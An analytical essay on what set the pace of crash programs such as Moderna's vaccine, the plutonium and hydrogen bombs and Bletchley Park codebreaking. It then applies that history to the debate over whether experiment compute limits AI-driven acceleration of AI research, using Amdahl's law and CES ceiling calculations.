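The American company Moderna developed its COVID-19 vaccine with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The vaccine contains mRNA, a molecule carrying instructions that the body's cells use to make a protein, in this case one found on the surface of the virus. To design the vaccine, the researchers mainly had to choose the protein and write the instructions for making it.

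| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists in China publish the genetic sequence of the virus | January 11 | |
| NIH and Moderna settle the sequence of the vaccine | January 13 | 2 |
| Moderna finishes the first batch for human use | February 7 | 25 |
| First volunteer receives a dose | March 16 | 38 |
| Phase 3, the large trial of whether the vaccine works, begins | July 27 | 133 |
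| Moderna announces the first interim result | November 16 | 112 |
| The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes the vaccine | December 18 | 32 |

The whole process took 342 days. Designing the vaccine took two of them, and 277 came after the first volunteer received a dose. By Amdahl's formula, designing it instantly would have made the project only 0.6% faster.

The two days don't include years of earlier work. Researchers at NIH and several universities had studied MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, and learned how to hold the virus's surface protein in the shape it has before it attaches to a cell. Antibodies against that shape are better at stopping the virus. Moderna had also spent a decade learning to make mRNA and get it into cells. If researchers had still needed to solve those problems in January 2020, the time needed to come up with ideas might well have determined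 when the vaccine was ready.

Manufacturing could also have caused a long wait after the trials. The US government avoided some of that wait by paying for large-scale production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so Moderna could start shipping doses within days of authorization. But there were far too few doses for everyone, so many people still had to wait for more to be made, and some US adults did not become eligible for a vaccine until April 19, 2021.

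### Counting cases

Researchers call the gathering of participants and cases trial accrual. The basic arithmetic is

cases = participants at risk × infection rate × time

In a vaccine trial, some volunteers get the vaccine and others get a placebo, an injection with no vaccine in it. If the vaccine works well, nearly all the cases of the disease occur in the placebo group. Moderna's trial enrolled about 30,000 people, half of them in each group. The first look at the results could come after 53 cases, and the planned final analysis required 151.

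Suppose a similar trial has 15,000 people in the placebo group, 0.5% of them fall ill each month, and the researchers need 150 cases. They will get 75 cases a month, so they need two months. Doubling the trial reduces this to one month. But volunteers receive their second dose 28 days after the first, and researchers start counting cases two weeks after that, when the vaccine has had time to work. The regulator also wants two months of safety data after the second dose. If all the volunteers join on the same day and the few cases in the vaccine group are ignored, the schedule looks like this:

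| | 30,000 volunteers | 60,000 volunteers | 120,000 volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second dose | day 28 | day 28 | day 28 |
| Counting of cases starts | day 42 | day 42 | day 42 |
| 150th case | day 102 | day 72 | day 57 |
| Two months of safety data | day 88 | day 88 | day 88 |
| Ready to apply | day 102 | day 88 | day 88 |

The first doubling makes the cases arrive 30 days sooner but brings the application forward by only 14 days, because the safety data become the slow step. The second doubling doesn't bring the application forward any further. Doubling the infection rate instead would have the same effect.

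In practice, volunteers join a trial gradually. Moderna took 87 days to enroll its 30,000, and a larger trial might have taken longer unless the company had opened more clinics. In September it slowed enrollment to recruit more Black and Latino volunteers, so that the results would better represent the people who would get the vaccine.

Infections then rose sharply across the United States, which sped up the trial. Moderna had planned its first analysis for 53 cases, but by the time it made that analysis in November it had 95, 90 of them in the placebo group. Two weeks later it had 196, well above the number planned for its final analysis.

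### Rules, caution and challenge trials

Critics of the process point out that Moderna had made a vaccine fit for human use by February 7, 2020. They argue that regulators imposed the ten-month delay that followed, and could have let people take the vaccine before the trials ended. Russia did something similar when it approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before the large trial had begun.

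Although a rule decides how much evidence is enough, the evidence was worth having because similar vaccines turned out very differently. The German company CureVac also made an mRNA vaccine against the same protein, and it too produced an immune response in early trials. But its large trial showed in 2021 that it prevented only 48% of cases, compared with 94% for Moderna's, although CureVac's was tested when newer variants of the virus were circulating. A government that bought vaccines based on early results alone could easily have chosen the worse one.

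Caution better explains part of the wait. On May 18 Moderna announced that its first volunteers had produced antibodies that blocked the virus, but Phase 3 didn't begin until 70 days later. The company used some of that time to run a Phase 2 trial with 600 people, make doses and prepare about a hundred clinics. Another 32 days passed between the interim result and authorization. If Phase 3 had started on May 18 and the FDA had authorized the vaccine on the day of the interim result, the 342 days would have become 240. Those 102 days are close to the most that Moderna could have saved while keeping the same large trial, assuming that cases would have accumulated at the same rate in the summer.

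Regulatory requirements took up most of the final 32 days. In October the FDA had said it wanted half of the participants to have at least two months of follow-up after their last dose. Moderna had a convincing result on November 16 but waited for that follow-up before applying on November 30. The FDA then took 18 days to review the application.

Pfizer, which was testing a similar vaccine with the German company BioNTech, had a delay that probably mattered less. In late October, after discussions with the FDA, it dropped a plan to look at the results after 32 cases, and its laboratory stopped confirming new cases for several days. When the laboratory resumed, there were 94 cases. Pfizer might have announced its result earlier without this pause, but it would still have had to wait until the third week of November for its safety data.

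The most ambitious proposal was to stop waiting for infections and run human challenge trials, in which researchers vaccinate some volunteers and then deliberately expose everyone to the virus. In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020) proposed replacing the usual large trial of whether a vaccine works with a challenge trial in young, healthy volunteers, plus a separate study of short-term safety in more people. They argued that this could save many months, and that the risk to each volunteer was low enough for an informed adult to accept. Tens of thousands of people told the advocacy group 1Day Sooner that they would consider taking part.

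Challenge trials can produce cases much faster than field trials. When British researchers eventually ran a challenge study without a vaccine, they reported results for 34 volunteers who had received the virus, of whom 18 became infected and 16 had symptoms. At that rate, a placebo group of 50 would produce about 23 symptomatic cases within a couple of weeks. The placebo group in Moderna's trial had about 57 cases per 1,000 people per year, so 50 people would have needed roughly eight years to produce 23.

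In *For now, it's unethical to use human challenge studies for SARS-CoV-2 vaccine development*, Kahn, Henry and colleagues (2020) replied that the benefits were too speculative to justify the risk. Doctors had no reliable cure to offer a volunteer who became seriously ill, and nobody yet knew the long-term effects of the disease. Results from healthy young people might also not apply to the elderly, who most needed protection. Supporters could answer that comparing the antibodies of older and younger people would help researchers judge whether the results applied to both. But in 2020 researchers did not yet know what level of antibodies was enough to protect someone.

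A challenge trial would also not have removed the need for a large safety study. If none of 3,000 vaccinated people has a particular side effect, researchers can be about 95% confident only that it affects fewer than one person in 1,000. With 15,000 people, the figure is one in 5,000. Even Moderna's large trial was too small to reveal the rare heart inflammation that doctors later found in some young men after mRNA vaccines.

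Preparation also took time. Researchers had to produce a pure supply of the virus, find a dose that infected people without making them too ill, and set up rooms to isolate the volunteers. The British government announced funding for this work on October 20, 2020. The first volunteer received the virus 137 days later, on March 6, 2021, by which time the United States had authorized three vaccines.

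This does not show how quickly a more determined effort could have moved, since the government began so late. If the work had started on April 1, 2020, and taken the same 137 days, the first volunteer would have received the virus in mid-August. Finding the right dose and then testing a vaccine would have taken at least several more weeks, so a result before October would have been difficult. A safety study of a few thousand people that started alongside Phase 3 in late July could have completed two months of follow-up by about the end of October. On those assumptions, a challenge trial might have brought authorization forward by five or six weeks. It could have saved more time if the safety study had also begun in May.

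## Cases where ideas or calculation set the pace

People had to wait for uranium, test flights or infections after the main design work was done. In some other crash programs, including one within the Manhattan Project, they waited for an idea, or for calculations to show whether an idea was any good.

### The plutonium bomb

Los Alamos at first hoped to use the same simple design for uranium and plutonium. In 1944 its scientists found that the design would not work with plutonium. The alternative, called implosion, was at an early stage, and unless Los Alamos could get it to work, Hanford's plutonium would be no use in the war. Seyl (2025), in *Engineering against the clock*, writes that a billion dollars of investment was at risk. That looks too high, since Hanford had cost $390 million by the end of 1945. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory in the summer of 1944 and created two new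 divisions to work on implosion.

Groves had expected plutonium to be so scarce that he agreed to a test only if the scientists could recover the plutonium after a failure. The project spent $12 million on a huge steel vessel to contain the explosion. By March 1945 Hanford was producing plutonium faster and the scientists were more confident in the design, so Oppenheimer told his staff to plan the test without the vessel.

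Wellerstein reconstructed the plutonium deliveries to Los Alamos from a published graph, so the weights below are approximate. Each bomb's core needed about 6.2 kg of plutonium.

| Date in 1945 | Plutonium received so far | Cores' worth | The bomb and its test |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 18 | 0.7 kg | 0.1 | Design frozen since the end of February; test planned for July 4 |
| May 30 | 6.4 kg | 1.0 | |
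| June 6 | 7.4 kg | 1.2 | Three days later, a committee gives up on July 4 |
| June 27 | 12.5 kg | 2.0 | Three days later, the committee settles on July 16 |
| July 11 | 16.2 kg | 2.6 | Test succeeds five days later |
| August 8 | 22.1 kg | 3.6 | Second plutonium bomb falls on Nagasaki the next day |

Los Alamos had received enough plutonium for one core 47 days before the test, so the engineering was ready later than the material. Oppenheimer wrote in June that nobody had really believed in the July 4 test date. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the date slipped because molds for casting some explosive parts arrived late and the plutonium schedule was tight. SAH Archipedia mentions only the casting. Bainbridge, who directed the test, recalled in *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test* (1976) that on June 30 every division leader gave the earliest date his work could be ready,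 and the committee then chose July 16.

The real gap was somewhat shorter than 47 days. Chemists had to turn the plutonium into metal parts, and Atomic Archive's history of the whole project describes how they worked out the techniques just before large shipments began in May. The army also needed a second core for a bomb to use in the war, and Los Alamos did not have enough plutonium for two cores until about June 27, 19 days before the test.

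The two were therefore nearly tied. If the designers had finished a year earlier, they would still have waited until at least May 30 for the plutonium, so they could have saved at most seven weeks, or about 5% of the 931 days between Roosevelt's authorization and the test. Getting the plutonium earlier would probably have saved very little time, because the explosive parts would still have been late.

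Much of the late work on the design side was also manufacturing. *Building the Implosion Gadget* (2010), a chapter of a technical history of Los Alamos, quotes progress reports by George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives division. In April he wrote that the main research gambles had succeeded and that progress increasingly depended on the supply of manufactured items. By May he thought the work involved so little research that summarizing it was impractical, and he stopped writing the reports. But most of the important components still had problems until shortly before the test, and most of them were changed at the last minute.

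Understaffed purchasing offices also caused some of the delays at the test site. Oppenheimer called a meeting in May to find out why urgent orders were arriving late. One of the main reasons was that the purchasing offices had hired no additional buyers since January 1944 because of limits on salaries. He got the limits adjusted and more buyers hired.

After the test succeeded, plutonium limited how many bombs the army could have. Hanford separated about 12.6 kg in August, enough for roughly two bombs a month.

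### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is a clearer case of a missing idea. In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to his colleague Edward Teller that an atomic bomb might set off a much larger explosion. American scientists worked on this from 1942, although the atomic bomb had priority. Calculations kept showing that Teller's favored design, the Super, would fail, as Chadwick (2026) recounts in *The spark of the Super*. In January 1950, after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman made the hydrogen bomb a priority, and Los Alamos assembled a remarkable team but still had no workable design.

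Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design for a hydrogen bomb in early 1951. Their first report on it is dated March 9, 1951, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb on November 1, 1952. The program took 33 months from Truman's directive in January 1950, about 13 before the report and 20 after it. If Los Alamos had had the idea at the start and still needed the same 20 months, the program would have been 1.65 times as fast (33/20). By comparison, instant design would have sped up Moderna's vaccine by a factor of only 1.006.

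The real gain would probably have been less than 1.65, because some of the preparation in those first 13 months was also useful for the new design. Counting from 1942 would make the search for the idea look much longer, but the work had low priority for most of that time.

Bethe's *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952) denied that the program had moved more slowly since the directive than was technically feasible. Bethe had worked on the program, so he was not a neutral judge. The memorandum also denied that the Soviets could have built a usable hydrogen bomb through straightforward development of what Klaus Fuchs told them in 1946. Spying had probably saved the Soviet Union a year or two on the atomic bomb, but in 1946 the Americans had no working hydrogen bomb design for Fuchs to pass on.

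In *Teller's Technical Nemeses*, Fitzpatrick blames a shortage of computing power for much of the delay. Los Alamos needed to know whether the Super would work, and it could not find out by building and testing one. In 1945 and 1946 it ran part of the problem on ENIAC, one of the first large electronic computers, as the machine's first calculation. The calculation used 95% of ENIAC's control capacity, and the scientists had to leave out several physical effects because the machine had too little memory. The results did not settle whether the Super would work.

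Los Alamos then began building its own computer. Teller and his colleagues hoped to have a full simulation by 1949 or 1950. The mathematician John von Neumann estimated that the calculation would take 100 people four years by hand. In May 1950 Teller was still complaining to him that the laboratory was in a state of "phenomenal ignorance" about the Super, and the computer was not ready until the spring of 1952.

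People sometimes got around the shortage by simplifying the problem. Ulam and his colleague C. J. Everett worked on a reduced version by hand and with slide rules. In Time's *The Work of Many Men*, Teller recalls that Ulam had results before anyone had finished writing the instructions for the electronic machine. The results looked bad for the Super but were not conclusive.

Nobody did a full calculation of the Super until the late 1960s, about 15 years after the first hydrogen bomb test, so the program turned out not to need the calculation it had been waiting for. A much faster computer in 1946 might still have helped by showing that the Super was hopeless, giving physicists a reason to look for something else sooner. Ulam got his discouraging results shortly before he had his new idea, which fits this explanation.

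But someone may have been able to reach the idea earlier, with the computers of the time. The physicist Richard Garwin, who helped design the device for the 1952 test, said that Teller had "thought of something everyone should have known". Chadwick also reports Jonathan Katz's argument that some of the key ideas were already in an earlier paper by another Los Alamos physicist, Emil Konopinski.

The new design was also easier to calculate than the Super. A group at Princeton did some of the calculations on other machines, and the Los Alamos computer was ready in time to help during the last few months before the test. Scarce computing power had held back the program partly because the Super was so difficult to calculate, and a better idea reduced the calculation needed.

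The program also had physical limits. *Making Light of the Light Elements*, a chapter of Fitzpatrick's thesis, treats computing as only one of several critical problems. Another was nuclear materials, which Los Alamos recognized as a problem later. One would expect that order if the scientists were still working out whether the bomb was possible, because a shortage of material matters less when nobody knows what to build with it.

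*Notes on Dark Sun*, an essay on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, argues that the hydrogen bomb program has more in common with AI today than the Manhattan Project does. One similarity it lists is that computing was a major bottleneck.

### Codebreaking at Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking center during the Second World War, produced calculations. German forces enciphered their messages on a machine called Enigma, and the codebreakers had to find its settings to read them. They used electromechanical machines called bombes, which a factory in Letchworth had to build one by one.

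*Historical background*, an edited version of a secret report from the end of the war, records the growth in the number of machines and the jobs they ran. It seems to give running totals for jobs up to 1943, so the yearly figures below for 1941 to 1943 are the differences between successive totals.

| Year | Bombes in operation at the end of the year | Jobs done during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2 | 78 |
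| 1941 | 16 | 1,266 |
| 1942 | 49 | 4,428 |
| 1943 | 99 | 9,193 |
| 1944 | 192 | 15,302 |

Bletchley had about 4.5 times as many bombes in 1944 as in 1942, based on the average of the counts at the start and end of each year, and they did about 3.5 times as many jobs. Output rose nearly in line with the number of machines. But the bombe section's staff also grew, from 630 at the end of 1942 to 1,939 at the end of the war. Bombes needed operators and mechanics to run, so these figures cannot show whether machines or people were scarcer.

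There is better evidence for the autumn of 1941. On October 21, Alan Turing and three other senior codebreakers bypassed their managers and wrote to Winston Churchill. In *Letter to Winston Churchill* (Turing, Welchman and colleagues, 2004), they told him that they were "well supplied" with bombes but that a lack of staff was delaying the work. A section that ran punched-card machines had stopped its night shifts, which delayed finding naval settings by at least 12 hours a day. It needed about 20 untrained clerks to restart them. Since May, another section had been unable to decode some of its messages from the Middle East because it lacked about 20 typists.

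The codebreakers also wanted members of the women's naval service to test the bombes' results, which they were doing themselves. They admitted that this had not delayed anything yet.

A shortage of about 40 clerks and typists was holding up work at Bletchley Park that depended on some of the most advanced machinery in the country. When its codebreakers wrote to Churchill for help, he ordered his staff to give them all they wanted "on extreme priority". The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill's help from Bletchley Park* reproduces the reply he received on November 18, four weeks after the letter. In it, he was told that Bletchley was getting its workers very rapidly, though not all had arrived.

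Later accounts give more weight to the shortage of machines. The International Churchill Society (2022) writes that the codebreakers were frustrated by a lack of resources for building bombes and by a shortage of staff. Stuart Milner-Barry, who delivered the letter to Downing Street, recalled in 1986 that afterward the bombes came faster and the staff shortages eased. The letter is better evidence of what was short in October 1941, because the codebreakers wrote it at the time and had every reason to ask for more machines if they needed them. They may have been a little tactful, though, because they did not want to criticize the commander who had got them the bombes.

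Milner-Barry's memory of the deliveries fits the numbers. Bletchley added 14 bombes in all of 1941 and another 10 in the first three months of 1942. The letter may not have caused the increase, since the decision to expand came earlier in 1941 and the factory needed time to build the machines. Still, once Bletchley had more staff, it could use more bombes, and it kept adding them for the rest of the war.

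Faster machines helped, as did having more of them. In early 1943 an ordinary bombe took 16 minutes to complete a run, while a new high-speed type, which began arriving that March, took a minute and a half. The German navy had added a fourth wheel to its submarines' Enigma machines in February 1942, which multiplied the number of wheel positions to search by 26. With the fourth wheel, a 16-minute run would have taken an ordinary bombe about seven hours.

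The codebreakers' skill affected how much they got out of each run. Before using a bombe, they had to guess some of the words in the original message. The machine stopped at each setting that fitted the guess, and someone had to check whether the stop was genuine. Turing estimated that a 12-letter guess with an unhelpful pattern of letters would produce about 820 false stops for each arrangement of the wheels, while a much better pattern would produce about one. Good judgment therefore saved machine time and checking, but the codebreakers still needed the machine.

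### The selection argument

Most crash programs are likely to look as if production or testing was the slow part, because governments and companies rarely fund a project until someone has persuaded them that it can succeed, and by then the main idea usually exists. Suppose scientists spend 20 years discovering a principle and a government then spends three years building a device that uses it. Someone who studies only the crash program will miss the first 20 years and may conclude that the thinking was quick.

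Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the Manhattan Project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and needed very little new nuclear physics to reach its goal. They think a crash program is a much riskier investment when the principles are unknown or still changing. Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *Moonshot science*, likewise attribute the success of large projects to earlier generations' investment in basic research. Moderna's two-day vaccine design also rested on years of work on related viruses.

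The Manhattan Project did not start with all the ideas it needed, however. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) notes that the government approved the project largely based on pen-and-paper calculations, before anyone had demonstrated a chain reaction. The project then ran into many unexpected obstacles that took new ideas to overcome, such as the discovery in 1944 that plutonium would not work in the simple design. So thinking can still cause the longest delay in a project that starts with the main idea, though this is less likely.

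A better test of the selection argument is a large campaign that began without the main ideas. The American "war on cancer" is probably the best-known example. On December 9, 1969, a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* told President Nixon that he could cure cancer, on the grounds that a country able to put a man on the moon should be able to do this too. In his 1971 State of the Union speech, which Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?* quotes, Nixon called for the same kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and reached the moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December.

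Some scientists had objected to comparing a cancer cure to a moon landing. Cook (2010) writes in *Scientific opposition to the war on cancer* that the science needed for a moon landing was well known, unlike the science needed to cure cancer. Sol Spiegelman, who directed a cancer research institute at Columbia University, compared an all-out effort to cure cancer to attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

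The National Cancer Act of 1971 provided nearly $1.6 billion over three years, according to Fred Hutch's *Nixon's War on Cancer* (2016), so a lack of money was not the obvious problem. The sum was close to the Manhattan Project's $1.89 billion, though a dollar bought much less by the 1970s. Frederick Appelbaum, a cancer doctor who was a medical student at the time, recalled that people suspected a genetic cause for cancers such as leukemia, but that there was much else they did not know.

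The campaign did not eradicate cancer, but Bunk's *Richard Nixon's war on cancer has lessons for Biden's new push* describes how the act greatly increased research funding and created a network of cancer centers. Appelbaum thinks it helped make later advances in treatment possible. The money paid for some of the basic research that a true crash program would have needed before it started. More than four decades later, Casadevall and Fang asked whether the field was ready for a moonshot and answered "Perhaps".

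This supports the selection argument, though one campaign can't prove it. Cancer is many diseases, so there was no single device to finish and test. Trials of cancer treatments can take years because doctors have to wait to see how long patients live, so much of the work would have been slow even with better ideas in 1971. But faster trials alone would not have been enough, since researchers did not yet know what many of the most useful treatments should target.

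Martin and Halina wrote that AI researchers also lacked the basic science, because they did not understand the principles behind intelligence. AI has since advanced a long way without a settled theory of intelligence. Researchers have made progress by trying changes and measuring the results, which makes the cost and speed of experiments especially important.

### When thought is the slowest step

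Ideas most clearly set the pace when every known approach fails, because more money would only buy more of something that does not work. Los Alamos was in that position with the hydrogen bomb in 1950. Adding scientists may help, but less predictably than adding machines to a factory, because nobody knows how many attempts it will take to find the missing idea.

Thinking can also be the slowest step when a promising approach exists, if the physical work gets ahead of it. This nearly happened with the plutonium bomb. Groves could build Hanford before Los Alamos had a working design because any plutonium bomb would need plutonium. If the plant had depended on the details of the design, construction would have had to wait for them, and the shortage of ideas in 1944 would have caused a much longer delay.

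When people have plenty of ideas but cannot tell which are good, the time needed to test them matters as much as the time needed to think of them. Suppose researchers try n ideas one after another, and each takes a days to think of and b days to test. The search takes

T = n(a + b)

If they need 50 attempts and a and b are both seven days, the search takes 700 days. Making the thinking instant reduces this to 350 days, the limit Amdahl's law would give. But if better judgment lets them find a good idea on the tenth attempt, they do a fifth as much testing and the search takes only 140 days, even if they think no faster.

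Thinking is the slow step in this sense only if a is larger than b, or if n is large because people choose badly. Scarce machines make b larger, as the scarcity of computers in the 1940s did for the Super. In automated AI research, a may become very small, but n depends on research judgment, where AI agents are still weak.

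## The case that experiment compute is now the slow step

Even if AI agents could think of research ideas instantly, AI companies would still have to wait for experiments to test them. People who think experiment compute is the bottleneck believe companies are approaching this point. In their view, the supply of chips determines how fast experiments can run, and each advance takes more experiments than the last because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

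Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, compares AI research to the development of the atomic bomb. AI assistance speeds up research work but does not by itself give a company more chips or data, and every experiment draws on the same limited computing power. Similarly, Linch writes that the time to a bomb would not have halved if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast.

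The history supports this. Faster design work would have gained nothing for the uranium bomb and at most about seven weeks for the plutonium bomb. But Linch thinks AI research is speeding up enormously. Linch argues that overall AI progress roughly doubled in speed in 2026 even though AI had sped up only one of its inputs, research work, which must therefore have sped up by much more than twofold. One can therefore accept that chips limit the gains from faster thinking and still expect very fast progress. The stronger claim is that those gains will soon run out unless companies get more chips.

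### Ideas have to be run

Tom Davidson disagrees with the stronger claim but gives one of its clearest statements in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He imagines a skeptic who begins, "ML is empirical. You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." (ML is machine learning, the kind of AI research that trains models on data.) Researchers have no theory that reliably predicts whether a new training method will work, so they have to train a model with it and see the results.

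Automated researchers can make better use of the chips, for example by fixing a bug before a run starts or stopping a run that is clearly failing. But the amount of waste is limited, and once it is gone, a company with ten million automated researchers can run no more experiments than one with ten thousand and the same chips.

Davidson's skeptic argues that even much faster progress would slow down, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month and needs 300 to double the efficiency of its algorithms. Each further doubling takes 50% more experiments than the last, and every experiment uses the same amount of compute. With a fixed stock of chips, the first four doublings take 3, 4.5, 6.8 and 10.1 months. If automated researchers choose experiments so well that they need only half as many, the first doubling takes 1.5 months. But the third takes 3.4 months,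 which is longer than the first would have taken without them.

The 50% is invented, but the direction is realistic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. Studies of software and AI algorithms have reached similar conclusions.

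The example leaves out one of Davidson's replies, which is that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. If a company needs only half the compute to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. The skeptics answer that what counts is near-frontier experiments, whose size is a sizable fraction of the largest training runs of their day, since a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run as

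E = x × (experiment compute / training compute)

Here x measures how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If results from runs a thousandth of the full size carry over reliably, x is 1,000. More efficient algorithms make both kinds of compute go further in the same proportion, so E does not change. If the company makes its training runs ten times bigger without adding experiment compute, E falls by 90%.

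### How far the skeptics go

Davidson was answering Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who made the argument in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They disputed the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps accelerating AI progress by improving its own algorithms, with no added hardware. Epoch had earlier put the chance of this at about even, assuming that researchers' effort was the only input. Erdil and Barnett thought this assumption was probably wrong. They argued that if research also needs data from experiments, the acceleration can last only until the company has to do the physical work of getting more chips.

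Part of their evidence was that, among the software fields they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress. Each was growing three- to fourfold a year. This is suggestive, but staff numbers were growing too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading companies' total staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Because compute and staff grew together, we can't tell from the trend which of them produced the progress.

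Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that programmers had been automating research for years, first with software libraries and then with AI coding tools, without an explosion of progress. That argument was reasonable in early 2025, but AI agents have since taken over much more of the work. Erdil and Barnett called their own evidence low in quality and said they could not rule out that AI research was an unusual case.

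Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, still doubts that an explosion on a fixed pool of compute is close. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years because the evidence did not justify more confidence. This is a weaker position than saying that a shortage of compute will prevent an explosion.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert sees compute as one of several limits on progress. His March 2026 Interconnects post, *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that a company could not usefully direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions and each extra agent adds less. He expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers, along with "time to run experiments". He also doubts that managers will let AI systems use billions of dollars' worth of compute on their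 own. In an earlier Interconnects post, *State of play of AI progress*, he wrote that progress was "too correlated with increased compute" for a self-sustaining loop to be believable.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, because progress gets harder and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. His figure is for the whole loop, so it does not show how much of the weakness comes from a shortage of chips.

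Naam's chart of the loop links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who roughly estimate a much smaller gap. They measure AI capabilities on an index that combines many benchmarks. By their calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. By that estimate, the loop would need to be about 1.7 times stronger, and they think it is strengthening.

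Two of the paper's authors discussed it in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They listed experiments, data, training compute and inference compute among the bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but did not find the evidence for any of these "overwhelming".

### A formula for the ceiling

Economists can express the skeptics' argument with a CES function, a formula for output from two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution. Davidson uses a version with equal weights:

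Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of AI software progress, K is experiment compute, and L is research labor, both human and automated. All three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily labor can replace compute. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and labor and compute are complements.

Now hold compute at 1 and let labor grow without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero. (When ρ is −1, for example, L^ρ is 1/L.) Only the compute term is left:

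Y = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

This is the fastest possible pace on today's chips, however many automated researchers the company has. The table gives this maximum for several values of ρ, along with the pace after smaller increases in labor.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labor | Pace with 1,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | about 6 |
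| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | about 1,000 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | none |

The last row is the Cobb–Douglas function, in which the pace is the square root of compute times labor and can grow forever.

A small change in σ, from 0.83 to 0.91, raises the ceiling from 32 to about 1,000. But with ten times the labor, every row except the first is between 2.4 and 3.2, so a company that had increased its research labor tenfold would struggle to tell which row applied to it.

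The ceiling also depends on the assumption of equal weights. If compute has a weight of w instead of ½, the ceiling is w^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.4, a weight of 0.3 gives a ceiling of 20 and a weight of 0.7 gives 2.4. In this model, w is also compute's share of today's research costs, provided the company spends efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If compute made up the rest, the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 would be about 2.8 instead of 6. This is only a rough guide, because the estimate is for training models and not for research alone.

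Automated researchers also need chips to run on, so no company can have unlimited labor and keep all its experiment compute. Because the ceiling is proportional to K, a company that moved a fifth of its experiment chips to running agents would lower its ceiling by a fifth.

Whitfill and Wu combine this ceiling with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their model, algorithms of quality A improve at a rate of

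θ × A^φ × F^λ

F is research effort, given by the CES function, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for wasted effort when many researchers work at once. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next step. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, F has a ceiling, so growth can become explosive only if φ is greater than 1, meaning that each proportional improvement makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

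### The estimate from manufacturing

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used one from US manufacturing, where Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval had estimated in 2014 that σ was 0.7 for labor and capital. This means that if wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machinery, manufacturers increase their machinery per worker by about 7%. They replace some labor, but not enough to stop labor's share of their costs from rising.

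An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of −0.43 and a ceiling of 5. Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4, which gives the ceiling of about 6 in the table.

Erdil and Barnett wrote instead that this elasticity would make a software explosion fizzle out after less than a tenfold improvement in efficiency. Their figure is for the total improvement, whereas the ceiling limits its speed. Epoch AI's post does not include the calculation, and Davidson was not sure where the claim came from.

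One possible explanation is that the acceleration can end long before progress reaches its maximum pace. At the start, with equal weights, 1% more labor raises the pace by 0.5%. If software then becomes ten times as efficient, so that the company can run ten times as many automated researchers on the same chips, 1% more labor raises the pace by only 0.27%. The benefit of each improvement has almost halved, and if new ideas are also getting harder to find, progress can start to slow.

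Erdil and Barnett offered manufacturing as "just one example" of inputs that complement each other, but it is weak evidence about AI research. A factory worker with no machine may have little to do, while a researcher waiting for chips can at least plan a better experiment. Davidson notes that estimates of how easily labor and capital replace each other in manufacturing also come from much smaller changes in their ratio than an intelligence explosion would involve.

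### Amdahl's law as a special case

When ρ is −1 and compute stays at 1, the CES function becomes

Y = 1 / (½ + ½/L)

This is Amdahl's formula with p = ½ and s = L. It describes a project that spends half its time thinking and half experimenting, one after the other. Even instant thinking would only double the project's speed, which is the ceiling in the first row of the table. Different weights correspond to different values of p.

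When ρ is between −1 and 0, the ceiling is higher because better thinking can replace some experiments, a substitution that Amdahl's law does not allow for.

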